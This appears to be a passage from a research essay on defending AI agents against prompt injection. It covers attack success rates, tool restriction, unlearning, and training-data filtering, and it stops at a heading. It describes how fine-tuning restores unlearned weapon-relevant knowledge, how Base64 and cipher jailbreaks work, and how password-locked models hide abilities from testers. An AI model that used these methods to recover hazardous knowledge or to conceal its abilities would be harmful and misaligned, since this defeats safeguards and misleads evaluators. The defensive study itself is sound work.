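In older results from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of prompt injections by itself and 89% with additional safeguards when it operated a computer. In May 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, considered one successful attack in ten still very bad, since even 99% would be a failing grade in ordinary software security.

Newer models can look almost perfect on a fixed set of attacks. In *Render Before Reading*, agents handled banking, travel and office tasks with tools, some of which returned text containing injected commands. Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed none of the commands and GPT-5.5 obeyed 0.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 83%.

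The experimenters then gave seven experts a total of 144 hours to find better attacks on the banking tasks and added attacks from two automated methods. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one of the collected attacks worked, first with the untrusted material as text and then as an image.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
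| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

These are worst-case figures, since a real attacker rarely has so many tries at the same task. But they show how much a fixed test can understate the risk. The image defence prevented about 90% of the successful attacks on Haiku 4.5 and about 2% of those on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so a developer can't assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another. The defence also lowered two of three models' scores on a software-repair test by 9 or 10 points, because a single misread character can ruin an edit. Scores on customer-service tasks fell by at most 2.1 points.

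Low rates can still add up. If an agent faces *n* attacks, each with an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At GPT-5.5's 0.8% attack success rate on the fixed attacks, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker who sends the same message to thousands of people needs only a few successes.

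The audio results are much worse than the best results for text and images. Even the lowest average in Liu and colleagues' study was 27%, from a model that often failed at its ordinary tasks. The gap is only a rough guide, because the studies used different attacks and mostly different models, but it suggests that denied authority is least dependable for sound. Withholding the ability to understand sound would also do the most harm to people who rely on speech.

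### When to remove the perception anyway

The fourth premise is true of ultrasound. A microphone that filters out ultrasound stops the attack before it reaches a model, and no training could do this with less effort. But a voice assistant has to hear ordinary speech to be useful, so the developer has to rely on it to ignore commands it shouldn't obey, which it won't always do, and limit the damage when it fails.

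One way to keep a model from acting on a command it hears or reads is to restrict what it can do rather than what it can perceive. An assistant that summarises recordings but has no access to email can't send anyone's calendar to a stranger, even if a recording contains instructions to do so. An assistant that does need email can ask the user before sending anything. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an attack meant to make the model read and email the user's calendar succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked for confirmation before sending. Carlini and colleagues warned that an attacker can fake a spoken confirmation, so a button on a screen is safer.

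The case for removing a perceptual ability is strongest when a successful attack would be serious, the system hardly needs the ability, and the attacker has no other way to send it commands. A warehouse robot that takes typed orders from a control room doesn't need to understand speech, so leaving that ability in gains the developer little and creates a risk that the robot will obey a command someone shouts at it. An agent that pays invoices is a harder case because it has to read documents from strangers. Its developer could block audio and video attachments, but an attacker could put the same command in the invoice itself.

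Even where there is a good case for withholding an ability, blocking the input is usually enough. The developer can remove the sound from a stranger's video while an assistant has access to a bank account, and let the same assistant listen to it in a session with no tools. A model that had lost the ability to understand speech couldn't use what was said in either session, and the developer would have to be sure that the ability was gone.

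## Whether an ability removed by unlearning comes back

A developer whose finished model already reads Base64 or understands speech can try to remove that ability by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen skill or piece of knowledge. Unlearning usually takes a small amount of extra training, which costs far less than training a new model. The fifth premise is that the removed ability does not come back.

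Most of the evidence concerns hazardous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, rather than reading, decoding or hearing. Unlearned knowledge usually returns quickly once someone trains the model further. How much this matters for a perceptual or decoding ability depends on who can train the model and what they would gain from doing so.

### A forget set and a retain set

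Researchers first proposed unlearning as a way to protect privacy and copyright, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The report's ideal is an unlearned model that does not show the unwanted behaviour in a foreign language, under attempts to extract it, or after a little fine-tuning. Unlearning often falls short of this and can damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

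The developer starts with two collections of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. To remove Base64, the forget set might contain encoded sentences with their decoded versions, and the retain set might contain ordinary prose and program code. Training normally lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts a set of examples. A simple unlearning method called gradient difference instead minimises

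*L* = −*L*(forget) + *α* *L*(retain).

The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse on the forget set, while the other term penalises it for getting worse on the retain set. A larger *α* protects the model's other abilities but makes it forget less.

This formula sets no limit on how much worse training can make the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and then had it unlearn Korean. Gradient difference raised its loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1. Guessing at random among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5, so the model was giving the correct tokens far less probability than random guessing would. The maximum entropy method avoids this problem by training the model towards random guessing on the forget set, and it produced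 a loss of 12.4. With both methods, the loss on English rose by less than 0.15.

Unlearning can also be quick. In an arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, ten training steps with maximum entropy cut a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%. Its accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 88% to 80%.

### Misdirecting the model's activations

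Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes what happens inside the model rather than training directly on its answers. Each layer of a language model computes vectors called activations and passes them to the next layer. RMU adjusts the weights to minimise

*L* = mean ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² + *α* mean ‖*h*(*z*) − *h*₀(*z*)‖²,

where *x* is text from the forget set and *z* is text from the retain set. The activations at a chosen layer are *h* in the model being changed and *h*₀ in an untouched copy. The vector *u* points in a random direction, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go.

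The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, so that later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were, and *α* again sets the balance between the two terms. In the Korean experiment, *c* was 6.5 and *α* was 1,200. RMU doesn't always do better than simpler methods. In the arithmetic experiment, it left accuracy at 7% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, both worse results than with maximum entropy.

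The researchers who introduced RMU in 2024 also released a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (Das and Roy, 2026, *Where, What, and How to Forget*). The questions measure dangerous ability only indirectly, since answering them is much easier than building a weapon. Each has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Successful unlearning should bring a model's WMDP score close to 25% without lowering its score on general tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects.

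### Gone or only hidden

A WMDP score can fall because the knowledge has left the weights, or because the model still has the knowledge but no longer produces it when asked. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to hide an ability. The model learned to give a strong model's answers when a problem came with the correct password, and a weak model's answers otherwise. Most of the weak examples included a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one. Anyone who tested this model without the password would conclude that it lacked the ability.

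In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods, including RMU, on WMDP and a new biology dataset. Rephrasing a question or showing the model five examples first could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy must then have started below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options, so some of these models had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the knowledge.

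Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world the model came from. In symbols, *θ* is the trained weights, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *Y* is the correct answer. The information is gone if and only if

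*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They collected facts that a model could not work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning when one event happened does not reveal when another did, so any improvement on the 157 must come from information that was still in the weights. They measured

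recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

With Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested, including RMU and gradient difference. This result covers facts learned in pretraining, and unlearning that reduced the model's performance on other material by no more than 5%. The rate slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even after allowing for guesses, most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

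Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning methods can look more robust when researchers test them on facts they just taught the model by fine-tuning. Models learn to decode Base64 in pretraining, so an experiment that taught a model a new cipher and then removed that ability might make unlearning look better than it is.

Retraining can restore an unlearned ability without involving the forgotten subject. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set, or Wikipedia articles that had almost nothing to do with hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues list this among the studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning restored what a model had supposedly unlearned. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored a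 model's original performance. This kind of unlearning seems to suppress an ability so weakly that almost any further training can disturb the suppression.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues measured relearning against a model that had never had the ability. They trained that model from scratch on the same English text as the original model, but with no Korean. This was practical because the models had only about 100 million weights.

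They first trained the original model to imitate the comparison model's output on English and Korean until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a network with random weights to imitate the comparison model in the same way. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, or 0.8% of the Korean text that the original saw in pretraining. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and recorded the best result an attacker could have obtained.

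The original model relearned Korean quickly, while the blank network took about as long as the comparison model. Before the fine-tuning, all three had behaved almost identically, so the difference must have been in their weights. Even thorough tests of a model's output therefore can't establish that an ability is gone.

Lee and colleagues realised that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output, could make unlearning last. A developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the result into a blank network, which learns the model's behaviour without inheriting its hidden abilities. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the new networks relearned much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as the comparison model.

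Distilling into a blank network takes about as much computation as the original training. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as maximum entropy, to get weights *θ*.
2. Shrink the weights and add random noise *N*, which gives *θ*′ = (1 − *γ*)*θ* + *γβN*.
3. Train the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one until its other abilities recover.

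When *γ* is 0, the weights don't change, and when *γ* and *β* are both 1, the result is a blank network. The noise level *β* made little difference, but with a higher *γ* the model relearned more slowly and needed more training to repair. At *γ* = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the original training text in the Korean experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as the comparison model did, using 60–80% of the computation needed to train the comparison model. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training text as material to keep or forget.

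These results are the strongest evidence that unlearning can last, but they come from very small models. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model that Google trained on 2 trillion tokens. Their resources limited the repair to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of that. UNDO slowed relearning here too, but it balanced forgetting against general ability no better than other methods did. The model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% at *γ* = 0.25 and to 25%, the level of guessing, at *γ* = 0.6. A large developer could run a much longer repair. One that already plans to distil a model could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

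### Making recovery slower

Two methods from late 2026 are meant to slow relearning without such a large training run. LOCUS, which Das and Roy introduced in November, changes only the parts of a model that matter most for the target ability. To find them, it takes hazardous questions and harmless ones on the same topic, copies activations from one kind into the other, one part of the model at a time, and checks where this changes the model's answer. It then removes the directions in which the activations for the two kinds of question differ, except those that ordinary tasks also use. Finally, it runs 100 steps of further unlearning, which change about 1% of the weights in the chosen parts.

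Das and Roy tested how well the unlearning lasted by fine-tuning unlearned models on 100 examples from the biology part of WMDP. They used LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that scored 64.8% before unlearning. Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain term.

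| Method | After unlearning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Changing activations | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model regained 85% of its lost accuracy in 25 training steps and nearly all of it in 100. After unlearning by LOCUS, it regained 25% in 25 steps, 50% in 50 and 76% in 100, and was still improving when the test ended. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-mini, each regained about 74% in 100 steps. Das and Roy therefore claim only that LOCUS delays recovery. The test didn't include a model that had never learned the biology, so some of the improvement may be new learning, but 100 examples could hardly have taught the model most of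 what it regained.

The experiment also shows that other tests can be misleading. Das and Roy trained a simple classifier to pick out the correct answer from Qwen3-8B's activations. The classifier was right more than 76% of the time before unlearning and about 31.5% of the time after LOCUS, not far above guessing. By that measure the knowledge was nearly gone, yet 100 steps of fine-tuning brought most of it back. Deeb and Roger had warned that such classifiers can miss information that is still in the weights.

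LOCUS offers better support for the third premise, that developers can remove an ability while keeping what users need. Qwen3-8B kept about 96% of its performance on general tests after LOCUS, compared with 87% after gradient ascent. Unlearning biology lowered its scores on the cybersecurity and chemistry questions by less than 1 point each. If the same precision were possible for decoding, a developer could remove the ability to read Base64 with little harm to the model's other skills, though the ability could return if someone trained the model further.

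Gradient sealing, described in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), tries to make the training itself less effective. It relies on the gates that many signals pass through inside models such as Llama and Qwen. A gate applies a smooth function to an input *u*, and training changes the gate's weights in proportion to the function's slope at *u*. The slope is almost zero when *u* is far below zero, so a gate whose input is pushed that low hardly learns.

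To find the right gates, the developer trains a throwaway copy of the model on the forbidden material and notes which gates open further as it learns. The developer then goes back to the original model and adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss:

*L*(seal) = mean of max(0, *u* − *τ*)²,

where *τ* is a negative threshold, such as −4. The penalty pushes each chosen gate's input below the threshold and has no effect once it is there.

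Li and colleagues attacked the protected models by fine-tuning all their weights on documents the defender had not used. After 125 steps on Zephyr 7B, an older open-weight model, WMDP biology accuracy was 34.1% with gradient sealing, compared with 65.4% for a model that had never gone through unlearning. But plain RMU did almost as well as sealing, at 34.8%. On cybersecurity, accuracy was 30.2% with sealing, 32.5% with RMU and 43.8% with neither.

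RMU failed easily in other studies, and it most likely did well in this one because the attack was weak. The attack used plain documents rather than questions and answers, and a single low learning rate on WMDP. Lee and colleagues used several kinds of attack on the same benchmark and found that a defence could withstand some and fail against others. A defence that has survived one attack may therefore offer little protection against someone who can try several.

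Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning something it had never known, using facts about invented authors. This matters to a developer who wants to keep customers from adding a missing skill. Sealing helped on some small models. On Llama 3.2 1B, it cut the highest score that the attacker reached without badly damaging the model from 50% to 28%. It didn't help on the largest model, Qwen3.5 9B, when the attacker and the defender had different facts about the same authors. After five passes through the attacker's data, that model scored 93% with sealing and 91% without. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

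The attack reopened the gates. In Qwen3.5 2B, sealing raised the average share of inputs below the threshold from 0.4% to 3.3%, and ten passes of the attack lowered it to 0.6%.

### Relearning a skill

Deeb and Roger's test requires facts that are independent of one another. They didn't use the original WMDP questions, partly because some of those questions test skills. Decoding Base64 is a skill with a single rule, so a model that trains on some encoded messages will get better at decoding others, whether or not it ever had the ability. The test therefore can't distinguish a recovered skill from a new one. To do that, a developer would need a comparison model, as in the experiments on Korean and arithmetic, which are the closest of these studies to reading or decoding.

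A simple rule is also easy to teach. The earlier ratio *n*/*m* compares the number of examples an altered model needs (*n*) with the number a model without the skill would need (*m*). Even perfect unlearning can only raise this ratio to 1, which does little good if *m* is small. For Base64, *m* is probably small, because the code amounts to a table of 64 characters and a way of regrouping bits. A short program can also produce as many practice examples as anyone wants. Someone who wants to restore hazardous knowledge has to find the facts and teach them to the model, which may be difficult and dangerous. Unlearning can achieve much less for decoding than for hazardous knowledge, because an attacker can easily teach decoding from scratch.

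Reading text in images should take more training to learn from scratch, because it depends on the vision encoder as well as the language model. But an attacker with the weights might not need to train anything. The experiments that switched off CLIP's reading heads used public versions of CLIP. If a developer built an assistant on one of these versions and published its weights with those heads off, anyone could replace the altered encoder with the public original. The same would apply to an altered public audio encoder.

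As the cipher attacks on Llama 3.1 8B showed, a model that had regained only part of its accuracy might already be vulnerable.

### Who can train the model

People who unlearn hazardous knowledge worry that someone will download the model and recover that knowledge. A perceptual or decoding ability is different because an attacker only uses it to get something else. Someone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, then make harmful requests in plain English, so they don't need to restore its ability to read Base64. For such attackers, the share of harm they would do anyway, *r*, is close to 1, so withholding the ability prevents almost none of it, whether or not the ability comes back.

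Withholding might still help people who run an open-weight model honestly and want protection from prompt injection. An attacker who hides a command in a picture cannot retrain the operator's model, and the operator has no reason to help the attacker. But the operator could restore the ability by accident. For example, a hospital might download a model that cannot read text in images and unknowingly bring the ability back by fine-tuning the model on its own records. Doshi and Stickland's result with unrelated data suggests that this could happen, although they tested knowledge rather than vision. The hospital could guard against this by testing the model on pictures of text after each round of training.

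A fine-tuning service gives the developer more control. The developer can inspect the customer's data and limit the number of training steps. Inspection alone would not be enough if unrelated text can restore an ability, since the data would contain nothing suspicious. Limiting the steps might work better with some unlearning methods than with others. In Das and Roy's experiment, ten steps restored about half of the lost accuracy after gradient ascent but only 9% after LOCUS. The developer can also test each customer's model before making it available, which is easy for decoding because a program can write the test and mark the answers. If the ability has returned, the developer can withhold that copy or filter its inputs.

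Users of a closed, hosted model cannot train it, so retraining by outsiders isn't the main threat unless someone steals the weights. Users can still explain a code within the conversation or reword their requests, and rewording was sometimes enough to bring back unlearned knowledge in Doshi and Stickland's tests.

Since users of a hosted model can't access its weights, the developer can also consider methods that leave the ability in place. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) train a model to represent harmful instructions internally as if they were harmless. They want the model to decline a harmful request whether it is in plain English or has digits in place of some letters. The method blocked more than 99% of one type of automated jailbreak. It also greatly reduced a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP while hardly affecting its general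 knowledge of computing. If it works as well on ciphers, honest users could keep the ability to decode them.

A hosted model's own developer is the most likely to restore a missing ability. Companies keep training their models after release to fix faults or add skills, and any of this training could accidentally undo earlier unlearning. A new version pretrained from scratch would learn Base64 from the web again. The developer would have to repeat the unlearning for each new model and test for the ability after every update.

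## Leaving an ability out of the training data

With data filtering, the developer removes the relevant material from the training data so that the model never learns the ability, whereas unlearning tries to remove the ability after pretraining. Filtering leaves no hidden skill for fine-tuning to restore, so an attacker has to teach the ability from scratch. But the developer must choose what to leave out before paying for a pretraining run, and can only reverse the choice with more training.

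In most experiments, the effects of filtering last longer than those of unlearning, but nearly all of these experiments concern factual knowledge, such as biology or medicine. The ability to decode a cipher may be harder to withhold, because a model that reasons well might work out the cipher without being trained on it.

### Sorting the documents

A pretraining collection is far too large for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered about 410 million web documents to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The full version of their filter has three steps:

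1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had collected from papers on the hazardous topics. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
2. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, processes the rest in chunks and gives each chunk a probability of being hazardous.
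3. If any chunk's probability is above a chosen threshold, the program drops the whole document.

Such a filter can make two kinds of error, and two fractions measure them:

recall = hazardous documents flagged / all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents flagged / all documents flagged.

The keyword search had a recall of 98%, so it missed about one hazardous document in 50. Its precision was only 44% to 58%, depending on the test set, so roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier returned much of that harmless half to the training data, but it also returned some hazardous documents.

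The threshold sets the balance between these errors. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so a document was dropped if the classifier estimated more than a 1.05% chance that part of it was hazardous. This removed about 5% of the documents from the last stage of pretraining. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%, keeping more ordinary science but also more hazardous text. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

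A filter for Base64 could be simpler and more accurate, because a program can search for long unbroken runs of the 64 permitted characters. For images, a text detector can find the ones that contain text. Filtering is therefore unlikely to be the hard part of leaving out these abilities.

### Models without the hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. Their strong filter dropped every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the last stage. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the last stage.

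They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test common in unlearning research. A model that picks the longest answer gets 46% on these questions, so they first discarded any questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is an average of four general tests.

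| Training data | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when the options were hidden. With the options shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, possibly because they could still rule out answers that looked wrong. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

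The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the hazardous topics, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Filtering therefore has an advantage over unlearning, which unrelated training can undo.

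Still, the attack used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material, since the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

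Filtering did not stop models from using biology information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models did well because they could still understand the biology in the summaries. Circuit breaking blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

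A model may still be able to use information left out of its training data if a user supplies it in the prompt. This may be tolerable for hazardous knowledge, because someone who already has the right paper gains less from the model. It is a much bigger problem for decoding, because a user attempting a jailbreak can explain a cipher in the prompt.

### Filtering single tokens

Dropping a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep models from learning it while preserving their knowledge of biology.

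Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. They tested two ways of handling medical tokens. In loss masking, the token stays in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

To measure the effect, suppose that a filtered model trained with an amount of computation *C* predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with *C*₀. The slowdown is

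*C* / *C*₀.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The models trained on token-filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

Token removal was also harder to undo with fine-tuning. To bring a 1.8-billion-parameter model up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after RMU, an unlearning method that misdirects a model's activations. The figure was 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. The document filtering result is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, though the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods.

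In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. They pretrained a model on filtered text and regularly inserted training steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one.

The effects of filtering don't always last, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could reverse the filtering relatively easily in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that proteins share many regularities, so a model that has learned them from the permitted proteins needs little more training to handle the missing ones. If so, the model's general ability made it easier to restore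 the specific ability that filtering had removed.

Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels and found that even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing data compensated for a poor classifier, but only in models large enough to learn everything else from the remaining data. They also warn that very capable models might learn the withheld ability from the few examples the filter misses. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from short French quotations on English web pages.

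Base64 has the same weakness, because a tutorial that shows one string next to its decoded text reveals part of the rule. But token removal would suit Base64 well, because a developer could replace only the encoded strings and keep the surrounding web pages and code, which would still teach the model to write software.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training of the much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary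 coding tasks.

Moonshot's test gives the model the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw and three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

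Further training raised the score by 57.2 points to 90.5% without the filtering, and by 47.7 points to 81% with it, so the filtering prevented about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the skill probably came with general practice at reading, writing and debugging code, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding what a program does and persistence in testing ideas, which good programmers also need.

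This was an imperfect test of filtering, though. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Kimi's launch post, so the cuts to its training data could not affect anything K3 had already learned. A model trained from scratch on filtered data might have scored lower.

Some evidence also suggests that gaps in training data can hold a skill back. K3 did much worse than leading American models at exploiting flaws, despite similar scores on general tests. The Decoder suggested that K3 might have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, which would contain few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block such requests. If so, K3's general ability did not immediately give it the missing skill. But the released K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score after extensive further training on data from which Moonshot had removed the hacking material.

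AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, which is a modest goal. By Moonshot's own count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts therefore brought K3.1 Pro below a model that people could already use, though K3.1 Pro can still hack.

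### CLIP trained without words in its pictures

The closest experiment for perception is *Less is More* (2023), in which Cao, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of CLIP at Apple on up to 1.1 billion pairs of images and captions. A text detector found writing in about 40% of the images. The researchers dropped those pairs and trained a model on the remaining 0.7 billion for the same number of steps as on the full set.

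The models were tested on 50,000 ordinary photos, each with the name of a category added that CLIP tends to confuse with the correct one, such as "goose" on a photo of a duck. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Ordinary photos | Misleading word added |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2 | 35.7 |
| Only images without text | 70.8 | 68.8 |
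| All pairs, with text blurred | 68.3 | 45.8 |

The misleading word lowered the ordinary model's score by 33 points and the filtered model's by 2. The random sample shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause this difference. Filtering prevented 94% of the damage. In Hufe and colleagues' experiments, switching off the reading heads in trained CLIP models repaired 60% to 73% of the damage. The tests differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that never teaching CLIP to read protects it better than removing the skill later.

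Accuracy on ordinary photos also rose by 2 points. Cao and colleagues think CLIP learns more about objects when it can't match captions to the words in a picture. A larger CLIP model gained only 0.3 points on ordinary photos, but filtering still raised its accuracy under attack from 41.5% to 74.6%.

Blurring the text in the training images worked much less well than dropping those images, possibly because the detector doesn't catch all the text. If it finds one sign in a street scene and misses another, blurring leaves the second legible, while dropping the image removes both. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the warning that a model can learn from the little that gets through a filter.

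They expected the filtered model to lose its ability to read, and suggested using a separate program for reading. They did not measure how well the model could still read, so the result shows that it resists misleading words, not that it cannot read at all.

### Missing facts and missing procedures

Filtering works best on facts that a model can't derive. If no training document gives the year of an event, for example, the model has little evidence to infer it from and no way to check a guess.

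A model can infer a fact that was left out of its training data if the data contains enough related facts. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris without writing out any reasoning, because the distances to a few known places determine a location. A developer who removes a dangerous fact but leaves many clues to it may likewise find that the model can still infer it.

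A cipher is easier to recover than most facts, because it follows a rule and a correct solution is easy to recognise. The Caesar cipher has only 25 shifts, and normally just one produces readable English. A model that knows English can try them all without having heard of the cipher.

Base64 takes more thought, but a good reasoner might still reconstruct it. The code uses 64 different characters, and 64 = 2⁶, so each can stand for six bits (binary digits). Computers usually store an English letter in eight bits. Four characters of Base64 therefore hold as much as three ordinary ones, because

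4 × 6 = 3 × 8 = 24.

"Reply in French" has 15 characters including spaces, or 120 bits, and its Base64 form has exactly 20 characters. The remaining step is to find out which character stands for which number. The standard order starts with capital letters, then lowercase letters and digits, and is among the first anyone would try.

None of the filtering studies above tested a code, but newly invented ciphers are a good substitute because they are absent from the training data, as if a perfect filter had removed them. In experiments by Handa and colleagues and by Rivasseau, strong models coped with invented codes, while weaker ones often failed. Filtering out a code may therefore protect a small model for some time, but the protection shrinks as models get better at reasoning.

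Filtering seems less suited to removing a model's tendency to obey commands than to removing its knowledge of facts or procedures. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies in which developers filtered out toxic text, and found that those models were not consistently harder to turn back towards harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Models learn to follow instructions from a very large amount of training, so a developer can't expect to stop a model from obeying text in pictures by filtering out examples of that behaviour, and would instead have to keep the model from reading the text.

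### Reading and hearing

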